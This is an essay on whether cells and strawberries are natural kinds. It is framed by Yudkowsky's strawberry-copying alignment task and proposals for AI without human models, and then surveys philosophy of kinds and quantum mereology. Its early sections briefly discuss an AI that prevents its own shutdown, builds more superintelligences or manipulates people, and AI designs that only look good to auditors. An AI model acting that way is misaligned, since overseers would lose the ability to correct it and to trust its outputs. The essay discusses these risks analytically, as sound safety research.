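# Whether cells and fruits are natural kinds that physics alone would reveal

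## The strawberry task and the question it raises

A natural kind is a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, regardless of why people group them. Gold is the usual example, because every gold atom has 79 protons and many of gold's other properties follow from that. Weeds are the usual counterexample, because a plant becomes a weed when a gardener does not want it there. Most everyday categories are harder to place. Biologists study cells and greengrocers sell strawberries without having to decide whether those words mark divisions in nature or are just convenient.

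We can make the question definite by imagining an investigator who has an accurate physical model of the world but knows nothing about people, and asking whether the model would contain cells and whether it would contain strawberries. Such an investigator was once only a philosophical thought experiment, but it is now also a design proposal in AI safety, where a well-known test problem mentions both cells and strawberries.

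### The task, clause by clause

In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky described giving an AI the instruction "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, which published the transcript. Harris had just asked about Asimov's laws of robotics, and Yudkowsky was answering people who think the hard part of alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) is finding the right sentence about being good. The strawberry task doesn't sound like a moral dilemma, but he estimated that getting the two strawberries onto a plate without the AI destroying everything else along the way is already 90% of the work,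 "if not 99%".

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the task the form used here, in which the AI places the two strawberries on a plate and then does nothing else. He also gave each part of the task a purpose. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires the AI to be capable. If the AI makes the copy rather than doing something else, its operators have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, that is a sign either that it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, or that it has absorbed a delicate human sense of what counts as inaction.

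Yudkowsky picked the task because the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology to make something that physics clearly allows. It is less clear whether the work needs a superhuman mind. People might be able to grow two fruits from genetically identical ovules, detached from any plant, at constant temperature and in controlled light. One rough guess from the online debate is that this would take a thousand researchers a hundred years. But small differences between the two fruits increase with every round of cell division, so the researchers would have to control the growth almost cell by cell.

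Yudkowsky did not explain the words "but not molecular" in the conversation, though their use is easy to see. Molecules in the watery interior of a cell jostle into new positions within trillionths of a second, so two strawberries that matched molecule for molecule would stop matching at once. The clause sets the grain of the copy. Cells have to correspond, and molecules can lie where they fall. (How closely two cells must correspond to count as identical is a further matter, and a vague one.)

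"Nothing else" cannot be literal, because the atoms have to come from somewhere and the machinery will warm the room. Defenders of the task read it as a ban on steering the wider world. They would give the AI a room full of supplies, or a football stadium full if it needs one, and expect events outside to go on much as before. Yudkowsky was concerned with much larger side effects. To make it slightly more certain that the strawberries are on the plate, an AI might build more superintelligences to help, prevent its own shutdown, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries. Critics object that an AI that cared about people would have good reasons to keep acting once the plate was full, so it might fail the test because it was well aligned. They also suspect that an AI that has exactly one goal and halts once it is achieved is harder to train than a useful and safe one.

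That dispute is about motivation, but the nouns in the instruction raise a separate problem. "Strawberry" specifies what the AI should copy, and "cell" specifies the level of detail. An AI whose model of the world has neither category cannot interpret the instruction as worded.

### AI that knows matter and not people

A language model easily learns the categories "cell" and "strawberry" because it trains on an enormous amount of text by people who already divided the world this way. Learning them is difficult for a human-blind model, an AI that learns from physical or biological data with information about people left out.

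*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the fullest case for building an AI without a model of people. Its main argument concerns auditing. Suppose an AI is built to design a transit system for a new city, and its designs for invented test cities look sensible. If the AI has no model of people, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the AI could not have aimed to make them look good. If it has learned what people approve of, the evidence is weaker, since a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good plan. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who studies past tests with one who studies the material. They grant that the problem never quite disappears, because engineers who repeatedly reject bad designs and debug the system are selecting for designs that get past them. But that pressure is weaker and acts less often.

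They also worry about mistakes. If a programmer accidentally flips the sign of an AI's objective, the result is less horrible when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people want. A system that accurately models human psychology is also only a small design change away from one that manipulates people. Two further reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts agents might end up with agents inside it, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this second possibility adds little risk.

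Others have sketched such a system. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, lists "behaviorist genies", which would model human minds barely or not at all but might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology. Under the STEM AI proposal, researchers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which read off what a network is computing, to check that it never considers anything else. A more recent, related proposal is the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which is meant to model the world itself and not merely human language, and only answers questions with probabilities. It is meant to have no goals, but it is not human-blind, because its model of the world still includes people.

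Keeping a model ignorant of people has drawbacks. Such a model cannot help align other AIs to human wishes. Human oversight of its reasoning also becomes awkward, because a system that learns from its overseers' corrections is learning about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the model is hard to use, which is the drawback that matters most here. Somebody has to turn a useful job into a "well-specified, human-independent" task, either by hand or with the help of systems that are equally ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as examples of such tasks.

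The strawberry task involves no people, so it seems to belong on that list. But its description uses the English nouns "cell" and "strawberry", and a human-blind model has no English. It also has no captions, botany textbooks, or photographs that someone framed with the fruit in the middle. If anything inside the model corresponds to either noun, that correspondence must have come from the physical data.

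In practice, human categories may still reach the model through its data. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them, and biological data carry more. A genome database with a species name on every file already contains biologists' sorting. If a model learned a strawberry category from those files, that would be weaker evidence about nature than if it had learned the category from unsorted measurements.

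### From microstates to categories

A few terms from physics and statistics help explain what finding a category in physical data would involve. A microstate is the complete physical state of a system. In classical terms, a strawberry's microstate is the position and velocity of each of its roughly 10²⁴ atoms. Four coins on a table are a simpler example. If the only physical fact about a coin is which side is up, the coins have sixteen microstates, from four tails to four heads.

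A coarse-graining groups many microstates together and ignores their differences. For example, counting the heads among four coins sorts the sixteen microstates into five groups, and the six arrangements with two heads all fall into the same group. "Identical at the level of cells" also presupposes a coarse-graining, an enormous one that puts two strawberries with different microstates in the same group.

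Entropy measures how much a coarse-graining keeps and how much it discards. It is the average amount of missing information about a system, and the unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the possible states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Four fair coins have 16 equally likely microstates, so their entropy is 4 bits, one per coin. The number of heads can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so its entropy is about 2.03 bits. Someone who learns only the number of heads is therefore still missing about 1.97 of the 4 bits.

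The definition does not favour counting heads. Any way of sorting the sixteen microstates into groups is a coarse-graining, however arbitrary, including sorting them by whether the first and third coins match. There are more than ten billion such ways. For the atoms in a strawberry, the number is too large to write down. One of those groupings is what people call "strawberry", and others are groupings nobody would ever want. A natural kind would be a grouping that there is some reason to prefer because of how the world is. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests for this. One is whether the category is observer-independent, meaning that investigators with different senses, goals and minds would all arrive at it.

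A learner usually meets a category as a latent variable, a quantity that it infers but does not observe. Suppose the four coins always come from one of two bags, one full of fair coins and the other full of coins weighted to land heads nine times in ten. A learner that sees only the throws will predict better if it keeps track of which bag the coins came from. Temperature plays the same role for somebody watching a gas gauge, and species for somebody walking through a field. The ontology of a mind or model is the set of objects and categories it uses to describe the world. A human-blind model has strawberries in its ontology if some variable inside it, or some combination of variables, does for strawberries what the bag variable does for coins.

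### Three questions in one

The question "Would a model of the physical world contain strawberries?" combines three questions: whether a pattern exists, whether a learner represents it, and how to direct the learner to it.

Whether a category exists depends on how the world is organised, and would not change if no learner had ever lived. Every category, even a useless one, exists in the thin sense that some grouping of microstates corresponds to the word. The interesting question is whether matter is arranged so that this grouping has some advantage over the countless others.

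What a learner represents depends on the learner as well as on the world. John Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical toy, illustrates this. It consists of an infinite grid of squares, each on or off, which all update together by a fixed rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five "on" squares, the glider, reappears every four steps, shifted one square along the diagonal, so it moves across the grid. The rule contains no gliders, yet anyone who watches the grid for a minute will see them. However, a program that applies the rule square by square predicts the path of every glider perfectly without having a variable for gliders. Whether a learner comes to represent them depends on its memory, what it observes and what it has to predict. A learner can also represent a group of things that are not physically close together. A model that learns from star charts may well represent Cassiopeia,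 although the constellation's five bright stars lie anywhere from about fifty to several hundred light years away and form a W only when seen from our part of the galaxy.

Even if the category "strawberry" exists and the model represents it, the operators still have to convey that the instruction refers to this category and not a neighbouring one. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the toy grid as a simple case of identifying a structure inside a predictive model, and holds that the same approach would apply to "strawberry" within a model of quantum field theory. The difficulty is easy to underrate because people convey categories to one another all day. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* states the problem as the request for "a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either", and assumes that people know well enough what they mean. A handful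 of examples will fit the fruit, but they will also fit anything with a red, seed-studded surface, or anything the operator would accept as a strawberry. A human-blind model is unlikely to settle on the last of these, which is part of its appeal, but its blindness to humans also means that nobody can explain a mistake to it in words.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* attributes to Yudkowsky a pessimistic view of pointing, in which a powerful AI's ontology may be so alien that no human goal translates into it reliably unless the goal is "natural enough." On that view, the old philosophical question matters in practice, because a natural kind would be the best candidate for something that translates. A more hopeful view rests on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that very different minds will converge on the same summaries of the world. Even if he is right,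 pointing would still require identifying the right variable in the model. A human-blind model could have a variable that tracks strawberries in every detail, and its operators might be unable to tell it from a neighboring variable that also responds to raspberries.

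## What would make a category natural rather than chosen

A variable that tracks strawberries seems better than one that tracks strawberries and a few raspberries. The obvious reason is that strawberries resemble one another more than they resemble raspberries, but this is hard to turn into a test. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if resemblance means having properties in common, and every property counts equally, then any two things resemble each other as much as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

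### Why resemblance is not enough

A predicate is what remains of a sentence when you remove a name, such as "is red" or "is heavier than a mouse". In a world that contains only two strawberries and a brick, all that matters about a predicate is which of those things it is true of. That leaves eight possible predicates, with one true of nothing, three true of exactly one thing, three true of exactly two, and one true of all three.

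The two strawberries share exactly two predicates, the one that covers just them and the one that covers everything. Each strawberry also shares exactly two with the brick, the one that covers just that pair and the one that covers everything. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because in every pair each member satisfies two predicates that the other does not. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) illustrates the problem by dividing the number of properties a pair shares by the number that at least one of them has. Here that gives 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or one third, for every pair. The philosopher Nelson Goodman stated the general rule that in a world of *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

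Some philosophers would exclude "is the first strawberry or the brick" because they count only a short list of properties as real. David Armstrong, for example, allowed combined properties such as being red and square, but no negative or either-or ones. Blumson argues that Armstrong's rules leave each thing with at most one property, so that no two things resemble each other. He prefers to keep all the properties and give more weight to the natural or important ones. That restores the common-sense verdict about the brick, but it leaves open the original question of which properties are natural.

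Biologists ran into the same difficulty in practice. Taxonomists of the phenetic school tried to classify organisms by overall similarity, with no theory about which traits matter. They plotted specimens on graphs with one dimension for each trait and took the densest clouds of points to be species. But as Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) point out in *Scientific kinds*, organisms have an indefinite number of similarities. The pheneticists therefore had to choose which traits to plot, and they used theory to do so. The builders of a human-blind model make comparable choices when they decide what its instruments measure and which of its errors count most.

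Goodman's better-known puzzle is about prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If their being green is a reason to expect emeralds first observed in 2060 to be green, their being grue seems an equally good reason to expect those emeralds to be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if first observed before 2050, green if not) would need a date to define "green". *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) uses a single theorem to treat grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of the same type of relativity.

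Philosophers call a category projectible if what is true of its observed members is a good guide to the rest. They have explained in different ways why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, since people have long used it successfully. W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", appealed to evolution instead. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes the sense of similarity as an animal endowment, presumably produced by natural selection. He says science gradually replaces it with the "remoter objectivity" of similarities drawn from theory.

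Goodman's answer doesn't help with a human-blind model, which has no language in which "green" could be entrenched. Quine's fits better, because training on prediction errors is also trial and error and could give a model a sense of similarity that works. However, neither answer solves the grue problem. "Green" and "grue" have exactly the same record of success until 2050, so only a bias of the learner or some fact about emeralds can favour "green".

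### Hidden essences

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam looked inside the things themselves for what makes a category natural. Kripke started with proper names. People can refer to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is false, so "Aristotle" cannot just mean whoever fits the usual descriptions. Kripke and Putnam extended the argument to words such as "gold". On their view, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature, or essence, as the familiar samples, so chemists could discover that some yellow, malleable stuff is not gold. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, adds that such an essence also explains why a kind's typical properties occur together, as atomic structure does for gold.

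Under this demanding test, all members of a natural kind, and nothing else, must share some inner property that causes the kind's typical features. There should also be no smooth transition between one kind and the next, just as no element lies between gold, with 79 protons, and mercury, with 80. The test rules out grue as well, because an emerald's structure explains why it is green, and nothing in that structure is due to change in 2050.

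Most philosophers of biology think living things fail the test for a natural category. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) argue that someone who has seen one electron has seen them all, but that this is not true of tigers. Biologists can't ignore the differences between members of a kind, as physicists can, because natural selection acts on those differences. A trait that every tiger shares today could also vary tomorrow without any animal ceasing to be a tiger.

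Michael Devitt replies that essentialism must still be true of species. Biologists can state reliably how many horns a species of rhinoceros has, and he asks what could explain this other than some inner, largely genetic property of the group. Slater sees no reason to expect a single explanation for every cluster of traits. Another response is to stop treating species as kinds. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull proposed that a species is one large, scattered individual, with organisms as its parts. Wilson and colleagues object that this proposal, even if it works for species, does not extend to the rest of biology. Nobody thinks that all predators, or all the molecules of transfer RNA in different people's bodies, are parts of one large individual.

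Even in chemistry, kinds are less clear-cut than the stock examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* reports a debate about whether microscopic structure alone can define chemical kinds. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, so knowing the number of protons in their atoms is not enough to tell which one scratches glass.

### Property clusters and what holds them together

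From the late 1980s Richard Boyd developed a looser account. Something must still hold a kind's properties together, but members need not all share the same inner property or have every typical outer one. On his view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together, along with the mechanisms that cause them to do so. Dogs tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth because they share ancestors, develop in similar ways and live in similar conditions, but a dog with three legs is still a dog. Boyd called the mechanisms homeostatic, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady, though he counted almost anything that makes the properties recur together. His account became popular among philosophers of biology, who apply it to cells as well as species.

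Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Boyd's account does not match the kinds scientists use. Microbiologists commonly define species of bacteria without mentioning causes. They build a family tree from a genetic marker, look for a match of about 70% in a test that compares whole genomes, and then check as many observable traits as they can. Ecologists treat predators as a kind, although a stork and a rattlesnake have little in common except that both prey on other animals. Boyd's account is about similarity, but members of one species also differ in regular ways, as males do from females and caterpillars from butterflies. The account is also too broad in some cases. If two separate lineages evolved the same traits, Boyd's criteria would put them in one species, while taxonomists, who classify by ancestry, would count two.

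Boyd accounts for differences between males and females by allowing a species' cluster of properties to include conditional ones, such as having a certain trait if male and in the first moult. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that such conditionals are too easy to produce. One could equally say that the Eiffel Tower would be green if it were a male duck, and no biological mechanism underlies either conditional. Boyd's defenders insist that some causes must sustain a bacterial species, whatever microbiologists care about. Ereshefsky and Reydon call this a philosophical overlay on the science.

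Ereshefsky and Reydon are probably right if the aim is to describe how scientists classify. But an investigator who knows only physics has no reason to classify as microbiologists do, so the reply from Boyd's defenders is stronger in that case. Even the 70% figure gives the defenders some support. Microbiologists have no theoretical reason for it and use it because genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide there, which is roughly what one would expect if the bacteria already fell into groups. Ereshefsky and Reydon would replace Boyd's criteria with three others: whether the sorting rules serve the aims of the classification, whether it is empirically testable, and whether it is doing better than its rivals. These are harder to apply than Boyd's without a classifier, because a model of physics has no taxonomic aims to check the rules against.

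The philosopher Carl Craver raised a different difficulty, this one internal to Boyd's account. On that account, two liver cells in different people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. We then need to know what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If it is a further mechanism, the same question arises about that one. If it is that they consist of the same kinds of parts, we need an account of kinds of parts. The regress could end at molecules or atoms, whose kinds might have essences. Slater doubts that it always does, since the lower levels of biological machinery are often as varied as the upper ones.

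Slater's solution is to drop the mechanisms. A thermostat is a perfectly good mechanism for keeping a guest room warm, he notes, but it won't keep the room warm if the wiring is unreliable. What matters for prediction is that the properties stay together, whatever the cause. He compares a good cluster to a clique of five friends. Anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can bet that Sarah and Tim are there too. The friends may leave a minute later, and that doesn't matter, so long as some of them reliably indicate the others. In terms of probability, a cluster *C* is "cliquishly stable" if, for many of its parts *s*,

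P(*C* | *s*) is high, and would remain high if circumstances changed in relevant ways.

(Having *C* here means having most of its properties, not necessarily all.)

Boyd's supporters worry that a cluster of properties with no underlying mechanism might be mere luck. Suppose an unbiased roulette wheel is going to land on red a hundred times in a row, and someone watches the first fifty spins. It is true that every spin lands on red, but the watcher has no good reason to bet on it. Slater replies that a fact can begin as an accident and still be secure. His example, from the philosopher Marc Lange, is the belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small band they descend from happened to lack the gene variant for B. A warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that, but a doctor in an emergency room can still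 rely on it.

Critics can object to the word "relevant" in Slater's definition because which circumstances are relevant depends on the field. An evolutionary biologist has to consider ancient weather that a doctor can ignore, so a cluster might be a natural kind for medicine but not for evolutionary biology. Slater accepts this but denies that it lets people create kinds at will, because once the range of circumstances is settled, whether the properties stay together across it is a matter of fact. He also suggests that some clusters, perhaps including electrons, would be useful to inquirers however their aims changed. For a human-blind model, the training data would presumably set the range of circumstances, and properties that stay together in every strawberry field might still separate in a laboratory.

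### Many classifications, or the ones that inquirers share

John Dupré accepts far more kinds than an essentialist would. His view, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that there are many equally real ways to sort the same things, and that these cut across one another. A biologist who studies ancestry groups earthworms with other animals and mushrooms with other fungi, while an ecologist can group both with the organisms that live on decaying matter, and neither is mistaken. Dupré also gives examples of plants that cooks and botanists sort differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that this view leaves room for more natural kinds than human categories capture.

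One objection to promiscuity is that it erases the difference between a natural kind and any list that somebody finds handy. A pluralist can reply that every classification must still depend on features of the things in it. "Footwear under $100" fails this test because it reflects a shopper's budget, but a great many categories pass. If Dupré is right, a human-blind model could divide plants accurately into groups that no human has a word for, and never form the category "strawberry". That would not show that strawberries were a human invention.

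In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall rejects the simple idea that natural kinds are the categories that best serve our purposes. It has the absurd consequence that if people had cared only about identifying three particular ceiling fans and one geranium, those four objects would have been a natural kind. Restricting the purposes to prediction and explanation helps, but the kinds still depend on which questions scientists happen to ask. So she requires a category to serve many inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them.

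Two features of the world make it possible for a category to be a bottleneck, one that inquirers with different interests would converge on. First, properties cluster, so inquirers who care about different properties in the same cluster will often draw the same boundary. Second, some components have many uses. Neurons appear in the ganglia of snails and the cerebella of seals, and they help to explain so many kinds of behaviour that researchers with different questions would still end up with the category. But inquirers won't always converge. Tooth wear can depend on local conditions, so an animal's teeth may look more like those of another species living nearby than like those of its own species elsewhere, and somebody who studied only the consequences of tooth wear might have no use for species.

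Franklin-Hall limits these inquirers to "neighboring agents", whose aims and abilities are within some distance of ours, and she concedes that we set the distance. A realist, who thinks nature has its own list of kinds, will object that this makes natural kinds partly our creation. Franklin-Hall agrees, but argues that the realist has a worse problem. A scientist interested in every detail and one who notices only the coarsest patterns would adopt different categories, and each would succeed by their own standards. Neither could therefore infer from their success that they had found nature's list, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our particular interests had led us to it.

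It is unclear whether a human-blind model counts as a neighbour, because it might track millions of variables at once and not need a summary that people need. This difference makes agreement between people and the model stronger evidence that a category is natural than agreement between two human sciences. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since it might show only that the model is very unlike us.

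### Patterns that save effort in prediction

Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not need a community of inquirers. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them piece by piece. He illustrated this with pictures of 900 dots, arranged in alternating black and white blocks with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter method is to describe the blocks briefly and then list the dots that noise has flipped. By the entropy formula from the previous section, that list takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is flipped, and about 422 bits if one in ten is. If half the dots are flipped, the list takes 900 bits, so describing the blocks no longer saves anything.

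Dennett also used the Game of Life. A person who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who updates every square, but will occasionally be wrong when a glider hits something. Dennett thought such patterns were real because they would make this saving in effort possible even if nobody used them.

Under this test, two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simple and rough, the other longer and more exact, and Dennett accepted both as real. A more serious objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. To someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the grue hypothesis is shorter than the green one. Information theorists reply that translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed length, roughly that of a dictionary, which matters less as the data grow. But the "green" and "grue" hypotheses differ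 in length by no more than a dictionary entry, so this reply does not settle Goodman's puzzle. It works better for large clusters of properties, where a good category shortens the description by thousands of times the length of its own entry.

Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, defends a related view, that a kind's naturalness is just its degree of projectibility. If so, whether a category is a natural kind may have no yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask how much the category predicts and in what circumstances. This view suits a model trained on physical data, which forms categories only because they help it predict.

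### Four questions to ask of any category

We don't need to choose between these philosophers before deciding whether cells and strawberries are natural categories. Their accounts suggest four tests, and a category can pass some and fail others.

1. Does the category support prediction? Finding some of its typical properties should make the others likely, including properties that nobody used to define it.
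2. Would differing inquirers reach it? This is the test of observer-independence, and agreement counts only if they have not copied the category from each other.
3. Is there a gap between the category and its rivals? If intermediate cases are common, a learner could put the boundary in many places and predict about equally well.
4. Are its edges sharp enough for the job? Here the standard comes from the task, since a boundary that is good enough for counting things may be too vague for copying them.

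Gold does well on all four, while hurricanes give a more mixed result. Knowing that a storm is a hurricane tells a forecaster much about its shape, its rotation and the warm water that feeds it, and a meteorologist from another planet would probably notice such storms too. But the official threshold, a sustained wind of about 119 kilometres per hour, does not fall in a gap between weaker and stronger tropical storms, which come in every strength. No one can say to the metre where a hurricane stops, either. These boundaries are precise enough for deciding which towns to evacuate, but they would not be precise enough for an order to build two identical hurricanes.

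## Finding objects in a physical description

All four questions assume that there are already separate objects to sort, but a microstate does not identify any. If a strawberry is on a plate, nothing in the list of atoms marks where the fruit stops and the plate begins. An investigator who knows only physics has to find that boundary. In quantum mechanics the problem applies even to atoms, because physicists normally choose by hand how to divide a system into parts.

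### Dividing a quantum state

In quantum mechanics, the complete state of a system is a vector of length one in an abstract space called a Hilbert space. The Hamiltonian, an operator that encodes the system's possible energies, determines how the vector rotates over time. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a two-dimensional space, and an operation called the tensor product combines two qubits into one system with a four-dimensional space. Splitting the combined system is harder, because given only its four-dimensional space, there are infinitely many ways to divide it into two qubits.

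Two coins roughly illustrate the problem. They have four microstates, and you can identify the right one by asking how each coin landed, or by asking how the first landed and whether the two match. A bare list of the four states gives no reason to prefer either pair of questions. In the quantum case, the alternative ways to split a system form a continuous range. The formula in Stoica (2026), *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, implies that it takes nine numbers to specify one split into two qubits and more than a million to specify one into ten.

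The choice between these splits has observable consequences. Two parts of a system are entangled when the whole has a definite state but neither part has one of its own. Stoica proves that for any two different splits, some state of the whole is entangled under one and unentangled under the other, and experimenters can measure entanglement.

### What the environment records

Physicists usually use decoherence to explain why large objects look classical. Suppose a strawberry were in a quantum superposition of two places. Light and air would bounce off it differently in each place, so their state would quickly become entangled with the strawberry's, and the two alternatives could no longer interfere detectably. Some states remain unentangled despite these interactions. Wojciech Zurek, who developed much of the theory, calls them pointer states. For everyday objects, these states usually have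 a fairly definite position, because the forces between things depend on where the things are.

Zurek later added an account of how observers come to agree, which he calls quantum Darwinism. In *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021), he points out that people rarely touch what they observe. Someone reading a page intercepts a tiny fraction of the light reflected from it, and other people can read the same page from other light. Only pointer states leave many copies of information about themselves in the environment in this way. *Environment as a Witness* explains that decoherence theory is about how information disappears from a system, while quantum Darwinism is about how the environment gains and stores it.

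One can count the copies. The mutual information between a system *S* and a fragment *F* of its environment is

I(*S* : *F*) = H(*S*) + H(*F*) − H(*S*, *F*),

where H is entropy (in its quantum version). It measures how much somebody who has the fragment can learn about the system. If *f* is the smallest fraction of the environment that provides nearly all the available information, there are about 1/*f* copies. For example, if a thousandth of the scattered light is enough, a thousand observers could each find out where the strawberry is without sharing any light. Zurek proposed this number as a measure of objectivity in *Quantum Darwinism, Classical Reality, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps* (2014). Touil, Anza and colleagues (2022), in *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*, proved a related result about what such a world must look like. If the correlations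 between a system and its environment contain nothing distinctively quantum, their joint state has to consist of branches, each of which pairs one pointer state with matching states of the environment.

This is close to the test of observer-independence, since *Redundancy of einselected information in quantum Darwinism* (2017) describes many observers who reach consensus from separate copies. But their agreement is not the same as independence from all observers. The records are also selective. Light scattered from a strawberry carries a huge number of copies of the skin's position, but far less information about any particular cell in the middle.

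A more basic problem is that both theories start with the parts already given. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) makes this objection to decoherence. Decoherence explains why certain states of a system are special, but only after an agent has decided what counts as the system and what as its environment, and quantum mechanics doesn't determine that decision. Quantum Darwinism also requires dividing the environment into fragments.

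### Searching for a classical-looking division

Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), tried to derive the division instead. They complain that in almost all applications such questions are "begged rather than addressed". They propose starting with a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian and an initial state, trying different ways to split the space into a system and an environment, and keeping the split under which the system behaves most classically.

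They require a classical system to have pointer states that stay mostly unentangled with the environment, and they require the property that distinguishes those states, such as position, to change predictably. Most ways of splitting the world into system and environment fail badly. Under a typical split, the system would quickly become almost as entangled with its surroundings as it could be, whereas Schrödinger's cat ends up in about two branches. Most Hamiltonians have no split that meets both requirements.

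For each candidate split, the procedure first finds the property of the system that the environment monitors most consistently. It then takes unentangled states in which that property has a nearly definite value, and calculates how fast two quantities grow:

S_lin = 1 − Tr(*ρ*²) and S_pointer = 1 − Σ *p*ⱼ².

Here *ρ* is the state of the system considered without its environment, and *p*ⱼ is the probability that the monitored property has its *j*th value. The quantity S_lin measures entanglement, and S_pointer measures how far the property has spread over different values. Each split's score is the larger of its two growth rates, averaged over the starting states, and the best split is the one with the lowest score.

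Carroll and Singh tested the idea on two identical oscillators, like weights on springs, whose positions affect each other. They began with the ordinary split, one oscillator on each side, and scrambled it in random steps. The ordinary split had the lowest score, and scores rose quickly as the splits moved further from it. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because they started from the split the test was supposed to find. They also excluded splits under which the interaction between the parts no longer dominates, including one that turns the pair into two independent oscillators, which physics students learn as the standard way to solve the problem. That split is arguably the most natural rival, because parts that never interact never become entangled.

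Carroll and Singh also fixed the sizes of the two parts in advance, and doubt that the search would be practical for large systems. Later numerical searches found that a single small system can have many splits with pointer states, some of which do not correspond to location in space. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) instead selects the split that scrambles information least, and finds points at which a tiny change in the Hamiltonian greatly changes the preferred parts. In simulated chains of quantum spins, the preferred parts were especially sensitive to such changes near a point where the chain's behaviour becomes exactly solvable. This sensitivity need not count against the parts, since melting an ice cube also changes which objects there are.

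### Why no unique division follows

Stoica made a more general objection in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), where he argued that no procedure of this sort can single out the parts we observe. He rejects the view that a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian and a state completely describe the world, and that space, particles and everything else follow from them.

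The simplest version of the argument uses only the Hamiltonian. A fair rule can't depend on arbitrary labels, so if we rotate the Hilbert space in a way that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, the rule must still give the same split. For ten qubits, at least 1,024 independent rotations leave the Hamiltonian unchanged, one for each energy state, but only 31 leave a given split into ten qubits unchanged. Most rotations that preserve the Hamiltonian therefore turn the split into a different one that is related to the Hamiltonian in exactly the same way, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them.

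This seems to contradict a theorem that Jordan Cotler and colleagues proved in 2019. They showed that a Hamiltonian that involves only a few parts at a time, as most in physics do, almost always fixes the split. The proof relies on one assumption, which they could support only with simulations. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) explains why both results can be right. Cotler's group counted two splits as the same if they are related to the Hamiltonian in the same way, while Stoica counted them as different. Soulas and colleagues prefer the first convention because rotating everything in a theory together changes none of its predictions. But they say that physicists, including Carroll, have read too much into the theorem. Once the theory includes a state as well as a Hamiltonian, splits that looked equivalent can differ in their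 entanglement. They add that a Hamiltonian can involve few parts at a time without being local in space, since Newton's gravity acts between two bodies at a time across any distance.

Soulas and colleagues then proved that the Hamiltonian and the state together can fix a single split. The proof assumes that every energy level is different and that the state includes some of each. Under those conditions, applying the Hamiltonian repeatedly to the state and combining the results can produce any state in the space. Soulas and colleagues then list how entangled each part should be for every such combination. At most one split can match the whole list. The list is infinite, and they concede that it has little direct physical meaning and that their method requires the number and sizes of the parts to be specified beforehand.

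Stoica replied in March 2026 that a fixed list can't account for how entanglement changes over time. If we redo the construction tomorrow with the same list, the new split will have exactly the same entanglement as today's, even though the state of the world has changed. We could avoid this by adjusting the list from moment to moment so that the split never moves, or by doing the construction once, at some special moment, and keeping the result. Stoica argues that both options are just more complicated ways of putting in the split by hand. He compares them to setting the electron's mass by hand and then claiming that it emerged.

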